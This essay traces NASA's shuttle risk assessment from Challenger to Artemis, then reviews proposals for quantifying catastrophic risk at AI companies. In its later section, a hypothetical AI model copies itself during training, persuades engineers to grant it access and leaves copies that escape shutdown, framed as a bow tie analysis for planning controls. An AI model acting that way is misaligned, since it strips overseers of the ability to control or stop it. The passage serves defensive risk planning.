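# NASA's probabilistic risk assessment after Challenger and proposals to quantify AI risk

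## How NASA judged shuttle risk without probabilities

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how dangerous a complex system is. Analysts list the ways the system can fail, estimate the likelihood and consequences of each, and combine these into an estimate of the overall risk and its uncertainty. They mainly use two diagrams: fault trees, which trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and event trees, which trace what could follow from an initial failure. NASA tried PRA in the 1960s but dropped it. The American nuclear industry adopted the method in the 1970s, and NASA returned to it only after losing the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. Researchers have since proposed that companies building the most advanced AI systems estimate the risks of those systems in a similar way, and NASA's experience is relevant to how much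 those estimates should be trusted.

The shuttle was a reusable spacecraft that first flew in April 1981. It had a winged Orbiter for the crew, three liquid-fuel main engines, a large external fuel tank and two solid-fuel boosters. The contractor Morton Thiokol built each booster's motor from four stacked steel cases. Two rubber O-rings at each joint were meant to hold in the burning gas. The shuttle's twenty-fifth flight launched in unusually cold weather, and a joint in the right booster failed. Flame reached the external tank, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff.

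### From failure analysis to flight

Before the accident, NASA had an elaborate safety process. It started with a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers listed the ways each component could fail and labeled the component by the worst effect that could follow. Criticality 1 meant that a failure could cause loss of life or vehicle. Criticality 1R meant that the item had a backup, so the same loss would occur only if every copy failed. Labels 2 and 2R covered loss of the mission. Items with any of these labels went onto the Critical Items List.

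A Criticality 1 item did not meet the program's requirement that most subsystems be able to survive a single failure and still bring the mission to a safe end. Engineers could redesign the item or request a waiver. To get a waiver, they wrote a retention rationale, the argument for flying with the item as designed. According to NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, the agency's account of its response to the accident, this argument drew on design, test and inspection data, failure history and operating experience. The request went from the project office to the shuttle program's control board and then to headquarters, whose approval allowed the item to fly.

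The process never required anyone to estimate how likely a failure was. A National Research Council committee of engineers audited the whole process in *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) and counted 2,369 Criticality 1 and 1R items on the shuttle at the time of the accident. Formally, all of them ranked equal. NASA managers tended to defend this by saying that the items were all equally catastrophic by definition. But the Orbiter had already had 56 Criticality 1 failures in flight, and none had led to the worst case. A manager could not tell from the list alone whether the worst cases were far-fetched or the crews had been lucky.

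NASA's handbook defined risk as "the chance (qualitative)" of a loss. The committee observed in the audit's chapter *Risk Assessment and Risk Management* that nobody formally estimated these chances or wrote them down.

Safety staff also carried out hazard analyses, which were supposed to serve as a second check. These started from dangerous conditions of any origin, including crew error and the environment, and were meant to use the FMEA as one input among many. But the National Research Council committee found that engineers often copied the retention rationale straight into the hazard report. A flow chart from NASA's Johnson Space Center showed arrows leading into the hazard analysis but none leading from it to the waiver decision.

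### The booster joint in December 1982

The paperwork for the joint whose failure destroyed Challenger shows what the process let through. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced the joint's history to a 1977 pressure test, in which engineers found that its metal walls bent apart under load and loosened their squeeze on the O-rings. NASA still listed the joint as 1R in 1980, counting the second O-ring as a backup, although it acknowledged in the same entry that nobody could verify the backup once the motor passed about 40 percent of its maximum expected pressure. After more tests in 1982, managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster program, accepted that they could not count on the second ring. They changed the label to Criticality 1 on December 17.

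The joint now needed a waiver, and Thiokol engineer Howard McIntosh had written the case for flying with one working seal. The National Research Council committee summarized the December 1982 rationale as a list of past successes: no failures in three qualification motors, five development motors and ten flight motors; no leaks in eight ground firings and five shuttle flights; and successful tests of 1,076 joints on the Titan III, the Air Force rocket whose design Thiokol had borrowed.

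The committee complained that information was missing. A shuttle motor had failed during a burst test, and O-rings had also eroded in the Titan program. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas had eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. The Rogers Commission found that this was the deepest such damage on that type of joint in any booster NASA recovered. Marshall had neither raised it at headquarters' readiness review for the next flight nor entered it in its problem-tracking system.

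The rationale also left out the differences between the two rockets. In the Titan, the insulation of neighboring cases fitted together tightly enough to keep most of the pressure off the O-ring. The shuttle motor had only putty in front of its O-rings, and Thiokol had designed the rings to take most of the pressure. A thousand good Titan joints are strong evidence about the Titan, but their relevance to the shuttle depends on how similar the designs are, and nobody argued that they were similar enough.

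Glynn Lunney, the shuttle program manager, agreed to the change of label after a telephone conversation with the booster project manager, without convening the control board. Michael Weeks signed the waiver at headquarters on March 28, 1983, a week before the next launch, and later told the Rogers Commission that the booster had seemed "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program." Lunney testified that he had still expected the second seal to work in most cases. The process reliably produced only a worst-case label, and some Thiokol and Marshall documents still gave the joint's old label, 1R, long afterward.

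Nobody updated the rationale as the damage mounted. From early 1984, when NASA raised the air pressure it used to check the joints for leaks, more than half of the missions came back with erosion or escaped gas at one of these joints. The analysts responsible also left out signs that cold made things worse, which they had thought inconclusive. An appendix to the audit later examined those signs statistically. The National Research Council committee saw this as part of a general fault in which missing data tended to make the case for flying look stronger. This is probably the episode's best argument for writing down a probability. An analyst who has to state an uncertainty must widen it when data are missing, but someone writing a rationale can leave the missing data unmentioned.

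### Why NASA had given up on numbers

Accounts differ on why NASA originally decided against using numerical probabilities. NASA staff told the National Research Council committee that the agency made this choice early in the Apollo moon program, apparently because it lacked enough statistical data. In the talk *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, Boyer (2018), the head of a risk analysis branch at Johnson, said that Apollo analysts had produced an estimate that people believed was too high, and that the agency then abandoned the effort until after Challenger. Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, put the estimated chance of success at "less than 5 percent" and wrote that the NASA Administrator ended the work for fear that the numbers "could do irreparable harm." Jones, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, took this account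 secondhand from a 1989 magazine article.

Both reasons could be true. An estimate based on little data depends heavily on its assumptions, which makes a frightening one easy to dismiss. The estimate may also have been wrong. Apollo landed six crews on the moon and lost nobody in space, which is hard to reconcile with a 1 in 20 chance of success. Jones credits this record to the care that fear of failure inspired, which surely explains some of it. But if the estimate was bad, NASA could have improved it. Instead the agency stopped estimating, which contributed to the shortage of data that was supposed to justify the decision. The National Research Council committee found that NASA's safety offices had hired no professional statisticians, that project engineers had no training in modern statistics, and that designers never got the failure data that statistical work would have produced.

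### One in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, asked people how likely the shuttle was to fail. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, gives their estimates of the chance of losing the vehicle and crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

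Feynman's main evidence against that figure was the history of solid rockets. A range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was reasonable if the early flights of new designs were left out, and that special care might make the rate a little better than 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew. A Johnson document of February 1985 stated that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0," and contrasted "numerical probability usage" with "engineering judgment."

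Feynman answered that if the risk were 1 in 100,000, flights would show nothing but perfect performance, but shuttle flights had shown eroded seals and cracked turbine blades. He also asked why, if engineering judgment was the standard, the engineers' judgment differed from management's by a factor of a thousand.

Estimates for the main engines showed the same spread. Management again claimed a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers estimated 1 in 10,000, Marshall's engineers 1 in 300, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman based his own estimate on the engines' record. They had run for about 250,000 seconds in all, with some 16 serious failures, only three of them in the second half of that time. He assumed one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. At about 500 seconds per flight, that gave one failure in 500 uses of an engine, not counting problems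 that engineers knew about and had not yet fixed.

Feynman also rejected the "safety factor of three" that officials had cited for the O-rings. Erosion had reached a third of the ring's radius, and in an experiment a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius. But the designers had intended no erosion. Feynman argued that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the design has failed and the bridge has no safety factor.

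NASA did have some numbers, which it needed because the shuttle was due to launch Galileo, a planetary probe carrying plutonium. According to Jones, the first study found that solid boosters had failed in about 1 launch in 40, and NASA then "decided to assume" 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. Johnson's own analysis gave the booster failure that later destroyed Challenger a probability of 1 in 100,000. Feynman's estimate, a chance of failure "of the order of a percent," was also rough, because it relied on uncrewed rockets of many designs, but a reader could see where it came from, whereas NASA's figures were probabilities in form only.

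### The Rogers recommendation and the 1988 audit

In the third recommendation of its June 1986 report, the Rogers Commission told NASA and the main contractors to review every Criticality 1, 1R, 2 and 2R item and every hazard analysis, and to identify what they had to improve before the next flight. It also asked the National Research Council, an arm of the US national academies, to appoint a panel to audit the work. The recommendation contained nothing about probability. NASA withdrew the existing waivers for all items in those four categories, made the projects reapply, and hired a second contractor to check each part of the vehicle.

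The National Research Council's audit committee, chaired by retired Air Force general Alton Slay, published its findings in January 1988. Its members included a professor of nuclear engineering and a manager of analytical methods from telephone research, two fields that already used numerical risk methods. The committee judged the waiver process subjective, with few formal criteria for approval or rejection. Nobody formally voted on waivers in the meetings its members attended, and a waiver was apparently approved if the discussion produced no action item.

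The FMEA also missed ways that one failure could lead to others. One committee member traced what would happen if a device for removing hydrogen from the Orbiter's water broke down. The FMEA listed two fairly mild effects. It omitted the possible shutdown of the evaporators that helped cool the vehicle during part of the flight, because the ground rules stopped the analysis soon after the first failure.

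Meanwhile, the review's new rules had roughly doubled the number of Criticality 1 and 1R items, to 4,686. Yet the list had little to do with what NASA was fixing. By then the agency had ordered 159 changes before the next flight, and only a handful, including 4 of the 48 for the Orbiter, had come out of the FMEA, the retention rationales or the hazard analyses. Most of the rest addressed old concerns from flight experience and ordinary engineering analysis, which people had time to work on during the long grounding.

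NASA explained that the FMEA is a tool for the early design stage, and that finding few new problems so late confirmed the original design. The committee accepted this but concluded that, in that case, NASA might have overrated the review and paid too little attention to its results. Engineers had known about many of the shuttle's weak points without any formal method, which supports relying on judgment. But they had no agreed way to show that one known problem deserved attention ahead of thousands of others.

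The committee's main practical argument for PRA was that it could rank risks. It noted that analysts assessing a modern nuclear plant typically identify several million sequences of events that could end in a core meltdown, of which 20 to 50 matter and five to ten account for 90 percent of the risk. NASA had responded to the committee's earlier prodding with a scheme for ranking critical items, but it was still qualitative, and the committee worried about its ambiguous measures of risk. The committee recommended that NASA apply PRA to the shuttle "at the earliest possible date," hire more people with statistical training, and make the probability of a failure, and of its worst effect, part of the formal criteria for a waiver.

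The committee warned that numbers "should not drive decisions directly" and that putting numerical analysis above sound technical judgment would be unrewarding and perhaps counterproductive. It also said that PRA was no substitute for good engineering and quality control. It wanted the numbers to help bring weaknesses to the attention of experienced people, who would still make the decisions.

NASA commissioned trial probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) of the Orbiter's auxiliary power unit, the similar hydraulic power unit in the boosters, and the system that pressurized the main propellant tanks, and said that any wider use would depend on the results. It planned to judge the trials by comparing them with its existing failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). The National Research Council committee thought this was the wrong test because a PRA could be valuable even if it found no new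 failures. It wanted NASA to ask whether a PRA would have helped with the original decisions, such as whether to grant a waiver for a Criticality 1 item.

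## How a probabilistic assessment works and how NASA's estimates fared

In Appendix D of its audit, the National Research Council committee defined risk as a table in which each row lists a scenario (s), its likelihood (l) and the damage it would cause (x). The committee wrote this as R = {⟨s, l, x⟩}. NASA's Critical Items List included the scenarios and the damage but not the likelihoods.

Engineers can mean different things by words such as "unlikely," so the committee proposed defining likelihood with a thought experiment. If the same shuttle were launched many thousands of times, the likelihood of losing it would be the fraction of launches that destroyed it. Nobody can run this experiment to find the fraction, but tests, flights and engineering knowledge all provide evidence about it. Analysts express what they know as a state-of-knowledge curve, a probability distribution over the fraction's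 possible values. A wide curve means that there is little evidence, so more testing may help. If the curve is narrow but centered on a high fraction, the shuttle needs a new design.

### From single failures to the loss of a vehicle

A new vehicle has flown too rarely for analysts to calculate this fraction from its flight record. They instead estimate the frequencies of smaller failures, for which they have more data, and combine them. Boyer illustrates this with a leak of hydrazine, a rocket fuel, aboard a spacecraft. An event tree starts with the leak and branches depending on whether sensors detect it, whether valves isolate it, and whether the fuel damages critical electronics. Each path ends in an outcome, such as the loss of the spacecraft.

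The probability at each branch can come from a fault tree. For example, the leak could go undetected because a controller failed or because both pressure sensors failed. Analysts multiply the probabilities when several things must all fail. When any one failure is enough, they add them, which is approximately correct for rare events.

Multiplying failure probabilities is accurate only if the failures are independent. If two valves each fail once in 1,000 uses, both would fail together once in a million uses, unless something such as an installation error disabled both. In Boyer's example, analysts assume that 4.7 percent of valve failures have a shared cause, which raises the chance of losing both valves to about 48 in a million. NASA had made a similar mistake with the booster joint when it counted the second O-ring as a backup, although the same bending of the metal loosened both rings.

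Each basic failure gets its own state-of-knowledge curve. Analysts start with a prior curve, based on similar components and engineering judgment, and update it by Bayes' theorem. For every possible failure frequency λ, they multiply the height of the prior curve by the probability of the observed data if λ were the true value:

new curve(λ) ∝ prior curve(λ) × probability of the data given λ

Analysts then rescale the result so that the total probability is one. A long run of tests without failures shifts the curve toward low failure frequencies, and a few failures shift it back. The committee called this "partly art and partly science," but thought it would help curb wishful thinking because analysts have to set out their evidence.

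Finally, analysts carry these curves through the trees to get a curve for each scenario, then add the scenarios' frequencies to get a curve for the frequency of vehicle loss. The simple version of this calculation assumes that the scenarios rarely overlap and that, given the data, the uncertainties about them are independent. Analysts can then break down the total to see which parts contribute most of the risk.

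Using whole curves also avoids a mistake that may have made the Apollo estimates too pessimistic. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) attribute the pessimism to analysts who allowed for uncertainty by entering conservative values instead of averages. Each value may look prudent by itself, but combining many of them can make the total risk implausibly high.

### The O-rings at 31°F

In Appendix E, the committee applied these ideas to the type of joint that failed on Challenger. It used records from the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA had recovered. Each flight had six field joints, where crews connected motor segments at the launch site. The committee fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to find how the chance of erosion in a joint's primary O-ring depended on the joint's temperature and the air pressure used in the leak check.

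Temperature had a clear effect and pressure did not, although NASA had suspected the higher test pressures. At the 200 pounds per square inch in use by 1986, the fitted equation was

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 8.3 − 0.17t

where p is the probability of erosion in one joint and t is its temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. At 53°F the right side is about −0.7, so p is about 0.33, which means roughly two eroded joints out of six. Flight 51-C had flown at that temperature in January 1985 and came back with two. At 31°F, the temperature predicted for the Challenger launch, p is 0.95.

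Erosion destroys a shuttle only if hot gas also gets past the primary ring (engineers called this blowby) and the backup ring fails.

| Step, for one joint at 31°F | Evidence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gas erodes the primary O-ring | Temperature model | 0.95 |
| Gas blows past the eroded ring | 7 of 24 eroded rings | 0.292 |
| Gas then erodes the backup ring | 2 of 7 cases | 0.286 |
| The eroded backup fails to seal | No failures on record | Unknown (q) |
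| The crew and vehicle are lost | Judgment | About 1 |

The probabilities of the first two steps multiply to 0.277, and those of the whole chain to 0.079q. The committee did not assign q a value because no backup ring had failed before Challenger and only a handful had been put to the test. But it listed engineering evidence that an analyst could have used. For instance, a Thiokol engineer wrote in July 1985 that if gas reached the backup ring in a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held.

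With six joints, the probability that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − 0.079q)⁶. This is about 11 percent if q is 0.25, and 39 percent if the backup is certain to fail once eroded (q = 1). Even if the backup fails only one time in 20 (q = 0.05), the probability is still above 2 percent, more than 2,000 times management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 for the entire vehicle. With q at 0.25 and the joint at 70°F, the probability is about 1 in 300. Even a manager who doubted all of these numbers could have seen a strong case for waiting for a warmer day.

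The committee stressed that this was only an illustration. It already knew which joint had failed, and it considered only one way for the joint to fail. The coldest earlier flight had been at 53°F, so the committee had to extend the equation 22 degrees below the flight data, which is why the 90 percent interval for the chance of erosion runs from 0.5 to 1.0. The later steps rest on very few cases, some from a different joint, at the motor's nozzle. With q at 0.25, the committee gave a 90 percent interval of 1.0 to 11.8 percent for the chance of losing a joint. The formula's answer of 11 percent is near the top of that range, so the interval probably understates how high the risk could have been.

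But the data were available before the launch, and the main thing missing was a figure for q.

### Adoption and Columbia

NASA adopted probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) slowly. *Modeling the Risk of U.S. Offshore Oil & Gas Exploration-Well Drilling* (Boyer, Cross and colleagues, 2018) reports that the agency began with the trial study of the auxiliary power units and had its first full-scope assessment of the shuttle in 1995. It then developed its own models and staff, and in 2004 it issued procedural requirements for PRA across its programs.

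The 1995 assessment gave a median risk of 1 in 131 per mission for a critical failure, with a 95 percent upper value of 1 in 76. Although it was called "full-scope," it left out meteoroids and orbital debris. The shuttle program later set an interim limit that accepted a risk of up to 1 in 200 from such impacts, more than half the total risk the assessment had estimated.

By then the shuttle's design was mature, and managers at first used PRA mainly to compare proposed upgrades. *Use of PRA in Shuttle Decision Making Process*, a presentation on the program's experience, describes how NASA later used PRA to inform flight readiness reviews, decisions during flights and the decision whether to fly a mission to the Hubble Space Telescope.

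Around 1990, the risk analysts Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck did an early study of the shuttle's heat shield. They modeled how debris strikes or weak bonding could cause the Orbiter to lose some of its thousands of protective tiles, and what would happen if heat then reached the systems underneath. They concluded that about 15 percent of the tiles accounted for about 85 percent of the risk, so maintenance crews could use the results to decide where to spend their time.

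In 2003 NASA lost Columbia and its crew of seven. Insulating foam from the external tank had punctured the leading edge of a wing during launch, and hot gas entered through the hole as the shuttle returned to Earth. The tile study had covered the right kind of hazard but not the part that failed, which was a reinforced carbon panel rather than a tile. NASA had also given the danger too little weight in its estimates for the whole vehicle. The New York Times (2005) reported that NASA's new rough estimate, about 1 in 100, was more than twice as high as the one it had issued before the accident. A spokesman said this was "because we have a better understanding" of the craft. By then NASA had lost 2 of 113 flights, or 1 in 57.

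After Columbia, analysts revised the model to include the new precautions of in-orbit inspection, repair and crew rescue. Hamlin, who worked on the model at Johnson Space Center, describes these changes and calls it a "living analysis." An estimate that analysts keep revising can reflect an accident much sooner than a retention rationale that nobody reopens, but it had still taken an accident to show that the old number was too low.

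### The risk of each flight, in hindsight

Near the end of the program, NASA analysts used the mature model to estimate how dangerous the earlier flights had been. They started with the final shuttle and undid the changes to its design and operation one at a time, back to the first launch in 1981. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) found that the risk had fallen in steps, by almost a factor of ten over 30 years. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the main sources of danger. The large reductions came after the Challenger and Columbia accidents had made those sources obvious.

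*First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) reports figures that the newspaper Florida Today obtained from the internal study. The study put the chance of tragedy at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, and 1 in 90 by the end. A later version put it at 1 in 12 for the first flight. Boyer's slides give an average of 1 in 90, with a 90 percent range of 1 in 127 to 1 in 63.

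*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) traces the changes in between to specific decisions. Redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40 percent. In the late 1990s, a federal directive led NASA to stop using Freon to apply foam to the external tank. More debris then hit the Orbiter, and the total risk rose by about 80 percent. A safety record would not have shown this increase at the time, because the shuttle kept returning safely. Changes after Columbia reduced the risk by about 35 percent.

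The shuttle flew 135 missions and NASA lost two, or about 1 in 68. If the reconstruction is right, NASA was somewhat lucky. At the odds Florida Today reported, the expected number of losses in the first 25 flights is 2.6, and only one occurred. The reconstructed risk was never below 1 in 90, so the other 110 flights add at least 1.2 expected losses, for at least 3.8 in total. If the expected number were 3.8, the chance of two or fewer losses would be about a quarter. The record is therefore consistent with the reconstruction but does little to confirm it. The early figures could also be too high, since the analysts knew which parts had gone on to fail.

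Feynman and the working engineers came closest to the shuttle's record, with an estimate of roughly 1 in 100. The 1995 assessment was within a factor of two. Management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 was too low by a factor of more than 1,000.

### Risks missing from the model

A PRA adds up the risk from the scenarios its analysts thought of, using their estimates of how probable each one is. NASA calls the risk this leaves out "unknown and underappreciated" risk. According to Benjamin and colleagues, PRA is good at finding how component failures combine through a system's intended connections. It is much worse at finding interactions that nobody designed, such as a tank shedding foam onto a wing. Tests of separate subsystems tend to miss these too, and flying the whole vehicle often enough to find them costs too much.

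Benjamin and colleagues tried to measure the gap between the total risk and the risk known at the time by recalculating the reconstructed risk of each flight as if neither accident had happened. They replaced the early probabilities of booster failure and debris damage with the much lower ones from the end of the program. Just before Challenger's last flight, the total risk was about five times this "known" risk. If the total was 1 in 10, a careful PRA in January 1986 would have given roughly 1 in 50. That estimate would have been far too optimistic, but much closer to the total risk than management's figure.

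This method counts only the dangers that the two accidents revealed, so it misses any that never caused a loss. It also treats the O-rings as something a PRA would have overlooked, although Appendix E suggests that an analyst who had looked at the temperature data would not have missed them. Some "underappreciated" risk comes from a lack of analysis, and better analysis can reduce it.

The gap between known and total initial risk varied a lot between programs. For the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers developed under extreme time pressure, the total initial risk was about ten times the known risk. For the American Atlas, it was about three times. The Delta rocket had almost no gap because its designers had started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. In all these programs and the shuttle program, total risk roughly halved over the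 first 40 flights as engineers fixed the problems that failures exposed.

The nuclear industry had a similar experience. The first modern PRA, a 1975 study of American reactors, predicted one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. Benjamin and colleagues count three core melts in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, four times the predicted rate. They consider only one of the three, at Fukushima, to have come from a known risk.

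They propose adding a margin to the calculated risk before comparing it with a safety limit. They suggest no margin for a design that has flown at least 125 times and whose risk has leveled off. For a new system built from familiar technology, under little time pressure and with safety as the priority, the margin should about equal the known risk. It should be about four times the known risk where the technology is new, the schedule is tight and cost matters at least as much as safety, and up to nine times in extreme cases. These figures are rough because most of the categories rest largely on the history of a single launch vehicle. But leaving out the margin means assuming that the analysts have accounted for every risk, which is hard to defend given the shuttle's history.

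### Crew-loss limits and Artemis

NASA now sets numerical limits on the chance of losing a crew. Boyer, Cross and colleagues trace these limits to Constellation, the canceled successor to the shuttle and the first program to include PRA requirements. NASA later moved to two numbers for each program. The threshold is the highest risk at which the program may proceed. Engineers must then keep reducing the risk toward a stricter goal where the technology exists and the cost is not prohibitive. For the commercial capsules that carry astronauts to the International Space Station, NASA set a limit of 1 in 1,000 for the ascent.

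NASA's risk limits for moon missions are much looser. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (2026) gives the thresholds for the first two landings of Artemis, NASA's current lunar program, as 1 in 40 for operations at the moon and 1 in 30 for the whole mission. The inspector general put the risk to Apollo crews at 1 in 10 and the shuttle's actual rate at 1 in 70, so NASA would accept about twice the risk per mission that shuttle crews faced. The inspector general also found gaps in NASA's plans for testing the landers and in its analysis of whether a crew could survive after a catastrophic failure that did not kill them immediately. The inspector general finished the report before NASA reorganized the program in February 2026 and moved the first landings to 2028.

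NASA was less willing to give a figure for Artemis II, the program's first crewed flight, which launched on April 1, 2026, to fly around the moon. At a briefing on March 12, Lori Glaze, who led the agency's exploration programs, said "I wouldn't actually put a number on it," as *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* reported. KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, noted that NASA had published such figures in the shuttle era and had put the chance of losing the uncrewed Orion capsule on Artemis I at 1 in 125. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said of these assessments, "I'm not sure we understand what they mean in reality." According to Scientific American, he said that historically only about half of new rockets succeed, but he thought Artemis II was "in a much better position than that."

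Honeycutt had reason to be wary, because the rocket and capsule had flown together only once and the shuttle's early risk estimates had been far too low. But a success rate for new rockets in general is a cruder number than a PRA for this vehicle would give. Benjamin and colleagues' approach would have let NASA publish its calculated risk with an explicit allowance for what the analysts might have missed. The margin they derived from the early shuttle would turn the Artemis I estimate of 1 in 125 into 1 in 25.

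## What Koessler and Schuett proposed for AI companies, and what has been adopted

A company assessing whether its AI could cause a catastrophe has less evidence than NASA had for Artemis II, because no such catastrophe has happened. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023), of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), drew on finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They wrote for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at least as well as people on a wide range of cognitive tasks. They did not mention NASA or Challenger, but they considered several methods NASA used.

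### How the review chose its methods

Koessler and Schuett started from an international standard, found more than 100 techniques and kept ten. They dropped techniques that covered only a company's own losses, neglected rare but extreme events, or aimed to keep people reliable at routine tasks. They also dropped many techniques developed for hardware, because they assumed that hardware failures matter much less to catastrophic AI risk.

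The hardware rule excluded much of NASA's toolkit. An appendix of excluded techniques lists failure modes and effects analysis, fault trees and event trees, and describes each as possibly too simple for catastrophic AI risks. Fault and event trees model fixed chains of events that either happen or do not, but an AI catastrophe could also depend on competition between companies, politics and how people react. The shuttle's history gives this objection some support, because PRA was weakest at finding interactions that nobody had designed.

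Koessler and Schuett objected to using the trees on their own but thought that variations of them could be very useful. They also said that companies should reconsider hardware methods in some circumstances, such as when they start using one AI system to keep another in check. Companies now use AI systems in this way. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes AI classifiers that guard its models against misuse. It also describes plans to have AI search the company's development records for worrying behavior by other AI systems. A fault tree is well suited to checking whether several such safeguards could fail for the same reason, as the two O-rings did.

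Koessler and Schuett preferred qualitative methods to quantitative ones because catastrophic AI risks are so uncertain. They still wrote that quantification "should at least be attempted," because numbers make concerns concrete and easier to compare. Of the ten techniques they reviewed, three identify risks (scenario analysis, "fishbone" diagrams of causes, and risk taxonomies) and two help a company decide which risks to act on (checklists and risk matrices). The other five analyze risks: causal mapping, the Delphi technique, cross-impact analysis, bow tie analysis, and system-theoretic process analysis, which examines how a system of controls could fail.

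### Three techniques and a model that copies itself

One of the review's examples is an AI model that copies itself during or just after training. In a bow tie analysis, the company draws this event in the middle of a diagram and its possible causes on the left. For example, the model might have access to the training software or to spare hardware, or it might persuade someone to give it access. Preventive controls, such as isolating the computers from outside networks or requiring several people to approve access, go between the causes and the event. The consequences go on the right. For example, copies might escape shutdown, or staff might not know whether they had found them all. The controls on that side include automated searches for copies and an emergency plan.

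The finished diagram makes it easy to spot a cause with no control in front of it. But it gives no probabilities, and it treats the causes and controls as independent, although a model that can persuade one engineer to grant access may be able to persuade the second approver too.

The company could estimate a probability with the Delphi technique, a form of expert elicitation. It would send a group of specialists the planned model's design, training data and computing power, along with what it knows about similar models, and ask how likely the new model is to become able to copy itself. The specialists answer independently and give their reasons. The company circulates the answers without names, and the specialists revise their own, usually over two to four rounds, until they agree or stop changing their minds.

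For short-term forecasts and known quantities, the Delphi technique usually works better than averaging individual guesses or holding an open discussion. Koessler and Schuett found only one study of its long-term accuracy, in which a panel correctly predicted the outcomes of 14 of 18 scenarios for the American mental health profession over 30 years. This is weak evidence that the technique can forecast something unprecedented, and they warned against taking the results at face value. Still, a Delphi exercise at NASA would have shown managers the engineers' estimates of shuttle risk without names attached.

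Once the company has estimated an event's likelihood, it can place the event on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against consequence, often with five levels each. It can then set rules for the cells, such as always acting on risks that score highest on both. NASA's Critical Items List in effect ranked only consequence, so even a crude matrix would have been an improvement. But matrices are easy to misuse. Splitting one risk into ten narrower ones makes each look less likely, and the company can't add up their ranks to get the total risk.

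When likelihood is too uncertain to estimate, the review suggests that a company assess vulnerability instead, based partly on the controls in its bow tie diagram. This avoids making up a number, but it returns the company to judging safety without probabilities.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The 2023 review left open how much risk a company should accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) addresses that question. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a decision-maker will accept. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, or about one failure in 114,000 years of continuous flight.

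AI companies had instead begun to use capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger extra safety measures. An example is the ability to give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. Capabilities are easier to test than risk, but they indicate risk only roughly, because harm also depends on who can use the model, what they want and how well society has prepared.

A company can use a risk threshold to decide directly whether to release a model. For example, it might decide that a new model may add at most 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance that terrorists acquire a biological weapon. Before release, it estimates the added risk. If the estimate is 0.03 points, it strengthens its safeguards and holds the model back until a new estimate is within the limit. In a softer version, a company that exceeds the limit must notify its board or a regulator, or run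 more tests.

The company can also apply the same limit indirectly. It builds a risk model, a map of the steps from a hazard to harm, and uses it to find the level of biological skill at which an AI system would push the risk above 0.01 points. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company works out which safeguards would bring the risk back down. Staff then test each new AI system for that skill instead of estimating the whole risk again for every release. American nuclear regulators use their safety goals similarly when deciding what to require of power plants in general.

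Koessler and colleagues favored risk thresholds in principle because they address harm directly. They observed that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that was. Measuring risks in a common unit, such as expected deaths, would help a company be equally strict about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder to decide afterward that whatever risk the analysts found is acceptable. A regulator can also set a limit and let companies find the best way to meet it.

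Koessler and Schuett's main argument against risk thresholds was that nobody can yet estimate AI risk reliably. There is little data from past incidents, and researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence about who might misuse them. General-purpose AI also has so many effects that someone has to decide which harms to count.

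Strict limits may also tempt companies to produce low risk estimates. NASA's optimistic assumptions about booster failure in its studies for the Galileo launch show how easily this can happen. Koessler and colleagues suggested that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask different experts to estimate different steps of an attack.

Choosing the limit is hard too. The maximum acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country.

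Koessler and colleagues concluded that risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them. They recommended using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and relying on risk thresholds more directly if the estimates improve. They thought regulators had more legitimacy than companies to set the limits.

This is close to the National Research Council committee's 1988 advice to NASA, and it seems right for numbers this uncertain. But it leaves companies a lot of discretion. In the paper, the other considerations that would enter a decision include whether a competitor is about to release a similar model. Such competition can put engineers under time pressure, and hidden risk in rocket programs tended to be largest where engineers worked under that pressure.

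### Commitments and laws

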